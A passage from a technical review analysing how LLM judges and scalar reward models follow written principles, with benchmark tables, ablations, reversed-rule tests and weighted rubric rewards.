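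Yu and colleagues also generated new answers for each principle, so their data doesn't systematically show the same answers under opposed rules. Such reversals helped scalar models in Pitis and colleagues' experiments. Because every answer was an attempt to follow the principle, the more capable models probably wrote better answers under most principles. A judge could therefore get many pairs right by recognising good writing.

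### Rewarding a correct ranking

The judge learns through GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described in the previous section. For each list, it writes 20 separate evaluations, and a program scores each one against the label. The score is

$$r = 0.15\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.85\,r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

The format part checks that the output contains reasoning, that a program can read the scores, that no answers are missing, and that the scores match the ranking.

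The accuracy part combines four measures. One penalises a reversed pair more heavily when the two answers' correct scores are far apart. Suppose the correct scores are 5 for answer A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Swapping A and B is a worse mistake than swapping B and C, though an ordinary rank correlation would treat them alike. If the penalty were simply the difference between the two correct scores, it would be 3 for the first swap and 1 for the second. The other three measures give partial credit for nearly correct scores, compare the spread of the judge's scores with that of the correct scores, and check the overall order and the top places.

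None of these measures grades the reasoning itself. The judge can write anything before the scores, and training reinforces reasoning that tends to precede a correct ranking. Over ten passes through the data, the judge could produce about 800,000 evaluations.

### Results on RABench

The table shows accuracy on pairs and Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, here multiplied by 100.

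| Model | Kind | Accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | Scalar head | 63.0% | 26.1 |
| GRM (3B) | Scalar head | 64.8% | 29.5 |
| FsfairX | Scalar head | 71.4% | 42.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | General judge | 64.3% | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | General judge, RewardAnything's base | 71.3% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General judge | 72.8% | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General judge | 80.7% | 61.5 |
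| RewardAnything-8B | Judge trained on principles | 81.9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | General judge | 82.5% | 64.9 |

Training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge by more than ten points on principles not included in its training, to about the level of GPT-4.1.

But some of the gain may come from more reliable output. If a model puts every pair in a definite order, its tau should equal twice its accuracy minus 100. For FsfairX this gives 42.8, almost exactly the reported figure. For Qwen3-8B it gives 42.6, but the reported tau is 53.0, which would normally correspond to an accuracy of 76.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows an even larger gap. This is probably because these two models often gave tied scores or output the program couldn't read, which lowered accuracy more than tau. Measured by tau, training still improved Qwen3-8B's judgement, but by the equivalent of about six points.

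Yu and colleagues trained a version of RewardAnything with the principles removed from both training and testing, and it scored 67.4% on RABench. With this score as the rule-blind baseline, we estimate from the earlier formula that RewardAnything follows the principle in about 44% of cases and GPT-4.1 in about 46%. These estimates are probably too low, because errors in the labels keep even a perfect judge below 100%.

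### Can scalar models generalise to new rules?

The three scalar models on RABench trailed RewardAnything by 10 to 19 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that traditional reward models struggle to adapt to explicit principles, but this gap doesn't show that a scalar head can't generalise to new rules.

It isn't clear whether the scalar models were given the rules. The appendix prints one set of instructions for RewardAnything and the other generative judges, and describes how the principle, prompt and answers follow it. Neither the appendix nor the main text explains how the scalar models received the principle on RABench. Their scores are either baselines measured without the rules or results from rules supplied in a format that was new to them.

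Unlike the scalar models, RewardAnything was trained on rules, and those rules came from the same collection as the test rules. Its training and test labels also came from the same four language models, with the same scoring instructions. Part of its advantage could therefore come from having learned how those four models score responses. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 have a similar advantage because they helped make the labels.

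FsfairX, the best scalar model, matched the untrained Qwen3-8B judge on accuracy, but the judge had a clearly higher tau. The gap between FsfairX and RewardAnything depends on the topic. On safety prompts, FsfairX scored 82.6% and RewardAnything 84.4%, while on coding prompts they scored 64.3% and 81.9%. Without principles, RewardAnything's accuracy on coding prompts fell to 57.5%, so principles seem to matter most for those prompts.

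A fair comparison would put a scalar head on Qwen3-8B, train it on Yu and colleagues' 4,000 lists with the principle in the input, and test it on RABench. Pitis and colleagues succeeded with a similar approach, which gives some reason to expect a large improvement. But RABench is harder for a model that reads one answer at a time, so the generative judge might still score higher.

### What the ablations isolate

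Yu and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time and measured accuracy on RABench.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.9% |
| No reward for the format | 78.5% |
| Reward only for exact matches | 78.2% |
| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 71.3% |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |

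Switching off the written reasoning at test time also lowered accuracy, to 73.9%.

The version without principles is a useful baseline, but it can't show that training on many principles made the judge better at following them. It also lacks the principle at test time, and any judge will do worse without the standard it has to apply. Isolating the effect of training would require a version trained without principles but given them at test time.

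Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a fixed target text, left the judge nine points worse than no training. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model memorised the training data, while reinforcement learning encouraged it to generalise. They also compare the fine-tuned version to SALMON, but SALMON uses a scalar head trained on comparisons, so the ablation doesn't test that design.

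Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) offer evidence for another explanation in *R3*. They also trained judges to apply a supplied rubric, using only supervised fine-tuning, and raised Qwen3-8B's score on RM-Bench from 72.4% to 81.4%.

The difference may lie in the texts the judges were trained to produce. Anugraha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, write out its reasoning for about 20,000 examples. They discarded those where its verdict was wrong and trained on the remaining 14,000. When they left the reasoning traces out of training, a 14-billion-parameter version scored 71.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 83.5% for the full method and 81.5% for Qwen3-14B without this training.

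In both projects, a form of supervised fine-tuning made the judge about ten points worse than its untrained base. Yu and colleagues' labels consist of scores and a ranking, with no reasoning. If they used these labels as the target texts, they trained the judge to stop reasoning, which could explain the drop. In that case, their result is weak evidence against supervised fine-tuning in general. R3's success doesn't show whether fine-tuning works as well for unfamiliar rules, because RM-Bench applies much the same standard throughout.

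### Two figures for RM-Bench

RewardAnything has two published scores on RM-Bench, 86.4% and 83.1%, both calculated from the same results. RM-Bench's official score is the unweighted average of the scores on its four domains, which differ in size.

| Domain | Prompts | RewardAnything's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 76.7% |
| Maths | 529 | 90.3% |
| Code | 228 | 75.2% |
| Safety | 441 | 90.2% |

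The average of the last column is 83.1%. Wang and colleagues worked out in *RLBFF* that the 86.4% reported by Yu and colleagues is an average weighted by the number of prompts in each domain. Maths and safety, where the judge does best, make up almost three-quarters of the prompts.

The choice of averaging method affects the claim that RewardAnything had the best overall result. Yu and colleagues compared its 86.4% with 83.9% for a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, another reasoning judge. But 83.9% is RM-R1's plain average, and its score weighted by prompts would be about 88.2%. RM-R1 leads under either method. On the hard cases, RewardAnything scores higher, at 81.5% after the correction compared with 76.7% for RM-R1.

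For this test, Yu and colleagues gave RewardAnything a principle that puts factual correctness ahead of length and presentation. They also varied the principle on the hard cases. The judge scored 82.5% when told to consider only correctness, 81.6% when length served as a tie-breaker, and notably lower when length and correctness had equal weight.

Yu and colleagues conclude that good principles state clear priorities. They found that a judge can score lower with "good responses should be accurate and detailed" than with the vague "good responses are preferred". They think a bare list of goals leaves unclear how the judge should balance them. But the hard cases often pair a correct, concise answer with a wrong, detailed one, and the benchmark always counts the correct answer as better. A judge that rewards detail should lose points on these cases. The lower score may therefore mean that the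 judge followed the principle, and the experiment is better evidence that judges follow rules than of what makes a good principle.

### Tests by another team

Wang and colleagues tested RewardAnything on JudgeBench, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The judge picked the better answer in 77.1% of pairs when it came first, 65.1% when it came second, and 62.6% in both orders. In about one in six pairs, the judge was right in only one order, usually when the better answer came first.

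It also did poorly on PrincipleBench, where it scored 73.5%, far below the 89.5% of Wang and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model, which is not given the principles. The comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage, because it has far fewer parameters and gets credit only if it is right in both orders. But if that requirement lowered its score by as much as on JudgeBench, about eight or nine points, its accuracy with a single order would still be only about 82%.

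The judge scored lowest on factual accuracy, at 61.7%, and much higher on avoiding repetition, at 82.1%. A small judge may interpret a rule correctly but lack the knowledge to apply it, and neither training on principles nor a clearer rule can easily fix that.

### Judges that write their own rules

Liu and colleagues trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, to write its own principles for each prompt and then evaluate the answers by them. They first ran a small experiment to test whether principles help.

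For each test case, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times. The filtered principles are those that led it to the correct result. The table compares them with no principles and with principles that each judge wrote for itself. Chat Hard contains difficult chat comparisons, and IFEval tests whether answers follow precise instructions.

| Judge and principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
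|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-generated principles barely improve performance, while filtered ones improve it significantly. The claim about self-generated principles fits three of the four comparisons. The exception is Gemma, whose own principles raised its Chat Hard score by nearly five points, more than GPT-4o ever gained from filtered principles.

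The second half is harder to interpret because the filter uses the correct label. Suppose the benchmark marks the brief answer about learning Python as the better of the two. A principle favouring brevity is then more likely to pass the filter than one favouring detail, and it will help another judge choose the brief answer even if brevity is no better as a standard. The filter can therefore pass information about the label to the judge, as could the criteria that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for Pitis and colleagues after seeing the voter's choice.

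A developer can't use this filter on new answers, which have no labels to check against. Gemma's filtered principles came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, so the filter may not explain all of Gemma's improvement.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose by less than two points on each test, even though every filtered principle had already led it to the right result once. We would expect a bigger rise if the principle largely decided the verdict, unless many cases had no principle that passed the filter. The experiment therefore suggests that a suitable principle can help, but not that a judge can find one or that the principle has much influence on the result.

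Liu and colleagues then trained their judge to write better principles. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the judge's own successful attempts. For some cases they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and found that the judge sometimes used it as a shortcut and wrote a less thorough critique. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if the best answer received the highest score and −1 otherwise. This teaches the judge to choose principles that reproduce the preferences in its training data. RewardAnything's training instead rewards agreement with a label made for the supplied principle.

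### Which judges let the user supply the rule

Any judge that reads text will accept a rule in its prompt. Whether it has learned to apply that rule depends on its training.

| Judge | Where the rule comes from in training | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | A supplied rubric | One answer or, from the second version, a pair |
| DeepSeek-GRM | The judge writes it | Any number of answers |
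| RM-R1 | The judge writes it | A pair |
| R3 | A supplied rubric | One answer, a pair, or a yes-or-no question |
| RewardAnything | A supplied principle | A list |

**Prometheus** is the oldest of these. The first version, released in 2023, was trained on about 100,000 examples with detailed rubrics, and its developers added pairwise judgements in 2024. It showed that an open model could learn to grade from a user's rubric, but the skill didn't transfer well. In Anugraha and colleagues' tests, Prometheus-2 had the highest correlation with the reference grades on FeedbackBench, which uses rubrics like those in its training data, but scored only 55.0% on RM-Bench, little better than chance. Anugraha and colleagues think it had probably specialised in one kind of rubric.

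**RM-R1** writes its own rubric for each pair of answers and then grades both against it. Sources disagree on whether users can change that rubric. Anugraha and colleagues list RM-R1's rubrics as customisable, while Wang and colleagues write that users can't specify or swap in their own principles. The two teams may mean different things by "customisable". A user can add a rule to the prompt, but RM-R1 learned to predict recorded preferences with rubrics it wrote itself, so its training didn't specifically reward following a user's rule.

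**R3** takes the user's rubric as input, and its training data comes from 45 sources. Removing the rubrics lowered a 14-billion-parameter version's RM-Bench accuracy from 83.5% to 76.3%. This shows that a description of the task helps the judge, but it doesn't test whether the judge would change its ranking under a different rubric. For pairs and yes-or-no questions, Anugraha and colleagues built the rubrics from templates with three different wordings. The rubric therefore seldom changes which answer wins, and R3 could learn much of this data without using the rubric.

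Anugraha and colleagues argue that every test case requires generalisation because its rubric is new. But a new rubric made from a template may differ little from an old one. On PrincipleBench, a 14-billion-parameter version of R3 scored 67.2%, below RewardAnything.

### Training a chat model from one written principle

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a written principle can replace a new preference dataset. They wanted a version of Qwen3-8B that refuses harmful requests, answers harmless requests that look dangerous, and, when it has to refuse, does so gently and offers an alternative. They wrote these aims into a single principle with priorities, which was not among the 200 used for training and RABench. A similar example on their project page puts safety first, warns against overly sensitive refusals, and then gives equal weight to warmth, appropriate humour and helpfulness.

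RewardAnything scored Qwen3-8B's answers to 2,000 safety prompts under this principle, and those scores were the only training reward. As a control, Yu and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same prompts with the same method, but used scores from Skywork-Reward, a scalar model they chose because it performs well on RM-Bench's safety questions.

The RewardAnything paper tested the resulting models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many of them superficially similar to dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe prompts. The model trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe prompts than the original Qwen3-8B or the control. It still refused most unsafe prompts, and more of its refusals were warm and offered an alternative. GPT-4.1 also preferred its answers on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality, but GPT-4.1 had helped label RewardAnything's training data, so the two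 may favor similar answers.

The case study shows that the approach is practical, since a developer with one paragraph and 2,000 unlabelled prompts got a model that behaved roughly as the paragraph described. It doesn't show how much the paragraph contributed, because RewardAnything and Skywork-Reward differ in training data and scoring method as well as in whether they follow a principle. RewardAnything might prefer warm refusals under almost any principle, and Skywork-Reward might prefer blunt ones. Running RewardAnything once with the gentle principle and once with a principle that calls for brief, firm refusals would separate the effect of the written rule from the judge's default preference.

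## Rules that contradict the model's default preference

When a rule asks for the answer that a reward model prefers anyway, a correct verdict is little evidence that the rule had an effect. The informative cases are those where the model would choose the other answer without the rule. Most benchmarks contain few of these cases or don't count them separately. On PrincipleBench, for instance, the Bradley–Terry model that didn't see the rules was wrong on only about one pair in ten.

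### Cases sorted by the judge's own verdict

*Omni-Reward* separates the two kinds of case for two judges from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its benchmark has 3,725 comparisons across nine tasks, including answering questions, describing videos and generating images, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and marked which answer each criterion favours, or marked a tie. They discarded 38% of the cases because a criterion was too vague or too specific, or because they disagreed about the verdict.

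In one case, two answers describe a video about fertilising roses. The first gives a smooth account from start to finish. The second includes more on-screen details, such as a company logo and several other garden products. The criterion asks for a coherent chronological flow, and the annotators preferred the first answer. A judge that favours detail by default would have to reverse its preference to agree with them.

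The judge first compares the two answers without the criterion. Cases where its verdict matches the annotators' label go into the "invariant" group, and the rest go into the "shifted" group. The judge then compares the answers again with the criterion. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 26.32% lower in the shifted group than in the invariant group, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.50% lower.

These drops are much smaller than they would be if the judges ignored the criteria. A judge that gave the same verdict both times would be right in every invariant case and wrong in every shifted one, a drop of 100 points. We can also estimate how often the judges were right when the criterion opposed their default. Let $A$ be a judge's overall accuracy with the criteria, $p$ the share of invariant cases and $d$ the drop. Then

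$$A = p\,(A_{\text{shifted}} + d) + (1-p)\,A_{\text{shifted}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A_{\text{shifted}} = A - p\,d$$

Leaving out ties, overall accuracy was 74.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 76.7% for Claude. *Omni-Reward* doesn't report $p$, but if it is between 50% and 80%, accuracy in the shifted group was 53% to 61% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% to 67% for Claude. This assumes the drops are in percentage points and also leave out ties. Under these assumptions, both models followed the criterion over their default preference somewhat more often than not.

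The shifted group also includes cases with no real conflict. Suppose the criterion is smoother motion, and the judge first picks the wrong video because it can't detect the difference. The case counts as shifted even though the criterion doesn't contradict any preference of the judge's, and stating the criterion won't help. Such errors make the judge look more resistant to written criteria than it is. Random variation has the opposite effect, because it puts some cases in the wrong group and so makes the groups more alike. Each judge's groups also depend on its own first verdicts, so the gap between 26 and 18 may partly reflect different cases.

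### A scalar model and a judge, both trained with criteria

*Omni-Reward* also trained one model of each kind. The scalar model learned with the Bradley–Terry loss from 317,000 pairs, of which 69,000 came with a written criterion. The generative judge, which writes a critique before its verdict, learned through GRPO from 10,000 examples drawn from the same collection. The two models also started from different base models, as the table shows. Accuracy is the average over the seven tasks that both models can do, without ties. The base-model rows give their accuracy as judges before this training.

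| | Scalar model | Generative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct |
| Training examples | 317,000 | 10,000 |
| Base model, seven tasks | 62.1% | 67.4% |
| After training, seven tasks | 74.5% | 69.7% |
| Base model, text only | 74.0% | 80.9% |
| After training, text only | 85.8% | 81.8% |

The scalar model started from the weaker base and finished almost five points ahead. This is evidence that a scalar head can use human-written criteria it has never trained on. It isn't evidence that a scalar head is the better design, because the scalar model had about 30 times as many training examples, and *Omni-Reward* calls its reinforcement learning a preliminary exploration. The lead is about the same when ties count as a possible verdict, but that comparison favours the scalar model. Its verdict is a tie when the two scores are close enough, and the evaluation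 used the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on the benchmark itself.

An ablation measured how much the criteria contributed. GPT-4o wrote each criterion to support one of the two answers in an existing preference pair, and three other models checked the label. The criterion could support either answer, so it could contradict the original preference. Training examples with that contradiction force a scalar head to use the rule, but *Omni-Reward* doesn't report how often they occurred.

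Without the 69,000 pairs, the scalar model's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 65.9% across all nine tasks. On text, it fell from 85.8% to 62.3%, even though the model still trained on 50,000 ordinary text comparisons. That is well below the 74.0% that the base model reached as an untrained judge. Losing a fifth of the training data is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Ordinary preference training seems to have left the model less able to use a criterion than before.

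The criteria made no such difference for images generated from text. Accuracy was 68.0% without them and 67.1% with them, even though 17,000 of the pairs with criteria involved such images. Perhaps the image that is better overall is also better under most criteria, or perhaps the model can't detect the details the criteria mention.

*Omni-Reward* didn't sort the cases into invariant and shifted for either of its own models. The scalar model's higher accuracy could therefore come from better default preferences, better use of the criteria, or both.

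### Four answers that each suit a different request

A benchmark can also guarantee conflicts by making every answer the right one for some request. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to each of a set of ordinary prompts, each in a different style. A style sets a level from 1 to 5 for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. Any two of the four styles differ by at least 8 levels in total, out of a possible 20.

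A language model then read all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be most suitable. For example, in a set of answers explaining what armed robbery is, a short, formal answer goes with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a long, chatty one goes with a request for help explaining the subject to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each new prompt has two paraphrases. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of answers and 13,164 prompts.

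As with a pair of opposed rules, a model that always ranks the answers the same way gets exactly half of the pairs right and picks the best of the four answers in exactly 25% of cases. Some styles call for loose or fragmented structure, which most reward models probably score low, so the right answer will often be one the model would not choose by default.

Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method. The table shows some of them, along with two baselines calculated from the design. The last column is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt gave the same complete ranking.

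| Model | How it scores | Pairs right | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar head | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Log-probability of "yes" | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ranks all four answers | 58.2% | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four answers | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four answers | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
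| Qwen3-235B | Grades each answer from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grades each answer from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Baseline | Always the same ranking | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Baseline | Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, did as well as a judge with 235 billion. Its accuracy was 70%, against a rule-blind baseline of 50%, so by the earlier formula it followed the preference in the prompt in about 40% of comparisons. The eight scalar models ranged from 50% to 70% accuracy, so the scalar head alone doesn't explain the result.

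The benchmark also included models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The chat model's probabilities can still serve as scores when compared with those of the model before training. A DPO model from the Tulu 3 family got 55.4% of pairs right, while a scalar reward model from the same family got 62.7%.

Several features of the test put the judges at a disadvantage. A judge that gives whole-number grades will often give two answers the same grade, and Zhou and Li count every tie as an error. This is how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could score 43.8% with this method, below chance. *Omni-Reward* shows a similar penalty on its own benchmark, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.6% when it compared two answers directly and 53.3% when it scored each separately. The question behind the "yes" score is also a poor fit,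 because it asks whether an answer is relevant and factual, while the four answers differ mainly in style. The comparison included no judge trained to apply supplied rules, such as RewardAnything.

The low consistency of the judges that rank all four answers should be interpreted with similar caution. Zhou and Li shuffled the answers before showing them to the judge, so a ranking can change because of the new order as well as the new wording. They don't report a run with the same wording and a new shuffle, which would measure how much the order matters. High consistency isn't necessarily good either, since a model that ignores the prompt gets 100%.

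Unlike the other tests here, RMGAP includes no written rule. Its prompts mostly imply the preference through a scenario, though some state part of it, such as the request for a legal definition that is "precise" and "objective". A model can therefore fail because it didn't work out what the user wanted, even if it would have followed an explicit instruction to be formal and brief. A scalar model could also do well on RMGAP and still disregard a rule in a separate field, because ordinary preference data train it to favor answers that fit the request.

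The benchmark also has no human baseline. A language model wrote each prompt to fit one of four answers, and that answer counts as right. Other models checked every prompt, and Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the cases, but two answers may sometimes suit a prompt equally well. Such cases may explain some of the gap between 49% and 100%.

### Reversing a criterion while the answer stays the same

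In the medical experiment described earlier, Bagaria and colleagues used Mistral-7B to reverse the clinician-written grading criteria for 1,000 conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged the same answer under both versions of the criteria. It changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama.

Most of the unchanged verdicts were two fails, which could both be correct if a response can fail both versions. Two passes are a cleaner test because no response can satisfy both versions. We can test whether two passes are rarer than they would be if the judge's two verdicts were independent.

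Gemma's answers passed 13.3% of the criteria in one version and 5.1% in the other. If the verdicts were unrelated, an answer would pass both versions 0.7% of the time (13.3% × 5.1%). The table shows the same calculation for the other outcomes and for Llama's answers, which passed 28.3% and 10.1% of the criteria.

| Outcome | Gemma, observed | Gemma, if unrelated | Llama, observed | Llama, if unrelated |
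|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | 16.8% | 17.0% | 32.2% | 32.7% |
| Fails both versions | 82.4% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Passes both versions | 0.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 2.9% |

The observed figures are almost exactly what we would expect if the judge's verdicts under the two versions were unrelated. A judge that understood both versions would never pass the same answer under both, but here an answer that passed under one was no less likely to pass under the other. Even the changed verdicts are therefore poor evidence that the judge followed the reversal. The difference between 16.8% and 32.2% can also be explained entirely by the judge passing more of Llama's answers.

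Gemma has only 8 double passes and Llama 31, so these small counts could hide a weak effect of the reversal. Good answers may also be more likely to pass any criterion, which would raise the number of double passes and offset some real rule-following. Mistral-7B may also have failed to reverse some criteria despite the manual check, in which case two passes could be right.

The classifier that saw only the criteria predicted this judge's verdicts well above chance, which suggests that the verdicts come at least partly from the criteria themselves. Balanced accuracy is the right measure here because the judge fails most answers. For Gemma's answers, always predicting the more common verdict would be right 89.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the classifier, but would reveal nothing about the criteria.

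Criteria that led to a fail were longer on average and more often contained words such as "fail" and "not". A classifier trained on the standard HealthBench criteria also did better than chance on a harder set, as did one trained on the harder set and tested on the standard one, so the classifier hadn't just memorised one set. If the judge's verdict depends mostly on how a criterion is worded, a criterion and its reversed version will each tend to get their own usual verdict whatever the answer contains, and we'd expect the two verdicts to be unrelated. Differences in difficulty between the criteria could still explain part of the classifier's success.

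In the related test with a fixed criterion, the judge passed 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, so it could tell them apart to some extent. Because the gap is so small, its failure to follow reversals may be due more to weak judgement than to a strong default preference.

The reversal result is limited evidence about generative judges in general. It comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model with no special training on rules, and another 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversals. The judge also sampled its words at a temperature of 1.0, and Bagaria and colleagues don't report how often its verdict changes when the input stays the same. The result is a good reason to avoid this judge for medical criteria, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often a strong judge, or one trained like RewardAnything, would follow a reversed rule.

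### When 1 means excellent

Judges that use a grading scale also treat high numbers as good grades by default. Kim and colleagues tested this default with the reversed scale described earlier, on which 1 means "excellent". After converting the grades back, they measured how much agreement fell beyond the judge's normal variation between runs.

They tested seven judges on five benchmarks: SummEval, which covers summaries; BiGGen-Bench, which has a separate rubric for each question; and MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, where two answers are graded separately and the grades are compared to decide which is better. The table shows the loss in percentage points for six of the judges. MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale, which makes exact matches rarer, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

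| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. In 25 of them, the loss was above 2 points and its confidence interval excluded zero. Larger judges did not always lose less agreement. Qwen3.5-122B lost more than the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks. The small losses for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 are encouraging, but the estimates are imprecise. On BiGGen-Bench, for example, GPT-5-mini lost 0.8 points, with a confidence interval that extends to 10.

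All of the judges followed the reversed scale most of the time, but some kept a substantial part of their habit of grading on the original one. On the four benchmarks with five-point scales, the six judges in the table matched between 62% and 85% of their original grades after conversion. A judge that ignored the new scale and kept writing the same numbers would have matched only where it had originally given a 3, because a 5 would convert to a 1 and a 4 to a 2.

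The effect depends on what the judge has to assess. On SummEval, six of the seven judges lost the most agreement on coherence or relevance and the least on consistency (whether the summary's claims match the source text). Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge is more stable when it can check an answer against something specific. Safety is an exception, with large losses despite fairly explicit criteria.

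For a reward model, it matters most whether the reversal changes the order of the answers. Kim and colleagues report the order of whole systems instead, ranking the language models in BiGGen-Bench by average grade under each scale. Five of the seven judges produced the same ranking both times. For GPT-4o-mini, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.29, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

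Averaging the grades from the two scales is a simple remedy, though it requires grading each response twice. On the two benchmarks with human grades, it brought the judges' grades closer to the human ones in 13 of 14 cases, usually by a small amount.

This test reverses what the numbers mean but doesn't change the standard for a good answer. A judge could handle it perfectly and still favour long answers when told to "prefer brevity". The test does show that a simple, explicit instruction can fail to fully displace a habit.

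### Recent judges and scalar heads

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, but only for its response to the scale. Weng and colleagues included GPT-5.6 Sol when they switched from a strict to a lenient safety policy, but a general shift towards "safe" could explain the result. Neither experiment shows how often a 2026 frontier judge would reverse its ranking of two answers when a stated rule requires it.

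Qian and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from images, using slightly older models. Their benchmark deliberately includes pairs for which a single criterion reverses the overall preference, but they don't score these pairs separately. GPT-5 agreed with people's overall choice in 65.5% of cases and with their choice under a single criterion in 58.8%, while Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in 65.1% and 58.4%. ImageReward, a scorer trained on overall preferences, agreed with the overall choice slightly more often (67.2%) but fell to 50.3% under a single criterion. That is a drop of about 17 points, compared with about 7 for the general models. The unfamiliar input format may again account for part of ImageReward's larger drop.

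None of these studies gives a scalar reward model a stated rule and then its direct reversal. The scale test has no exact equivalent for such a model, because training fixes which direction of the score means "better" and the model writes no grade whose meaning an instruction could change. The nearest evidence remains Pitis and colleagues' rule that rewards bad answers. Under that rule, their scalar model trained on opposed criteria reversed an estimated half to three-quarters of its rankings.

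## Checklists and rule-based graders as training rewards

Guidelines for a real product can run to many pages and set different rules for different requests. A developer can turn them into a reward by splitting them into short statements that are true or false of an answer, having a language model, called a grader, check each statement, and combining the results with a formula.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) described a rule-based grader used in training at OpenAI. Their guideline covers when a chatbot should refuse a request and how it should word the refusal. They split it into propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language", and wrote a classification prompt for each. The prompt explains the guideline and tells the grader to answer only yes or no. The probabilities the grader assigns to these two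 words give the probability that the proposition is true, so the grader is a yes/no scorer applied to one narrow rule at a time.

Mu and colleagues chose narrow rules because they had observed that language models are more accurate at detecting an apology in a text than at judging how well the text fits a long policy. Narrow rules still require a capable grader. On 518 answers the researchers labelled by hand, a grader of about GPT-4's size got 93.6% of the propositions right on average, while one trained with about 0.5% of the compute got 74.8%. They had used the same answers to improve the grading prompts, so accuracy on new answers may be lower.

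### A weighted sum

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. The table applies an invented rubric of four items to the two answers about learning Python.

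| Item | Weight | Brief answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends practice on small projects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a place to get help | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sets out the topics in order | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Fits in two sentences | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 8 | 6 |

The brief answer wins by 2. Now suppose the developer decides that short answers are a fault and changes the last weight from +4 to −4. The brief answer's total falls to 0, the detailed answer's stays at 6, and the ranking reverses. In general, changing the sign of item $j$ changes the margin between two answers by

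$$-2\,w_j\,\big(c_j(x,y_1) - c_j(x,y_2)\big)$$

which here is −8, taking the margin from +2 to −6. The sign change reverses the ranking because the length item contributes 4 to the margin and the other three together contribute −2. This is the earlier condition that a rule's effect must exceed the default margin, with the other items now supplying that margin. Changing the sign of "names a place to get help" would produce a tie. Changing the sign of "recommends practice on small projects" would lower both totals by 6 and leave the margin alone.

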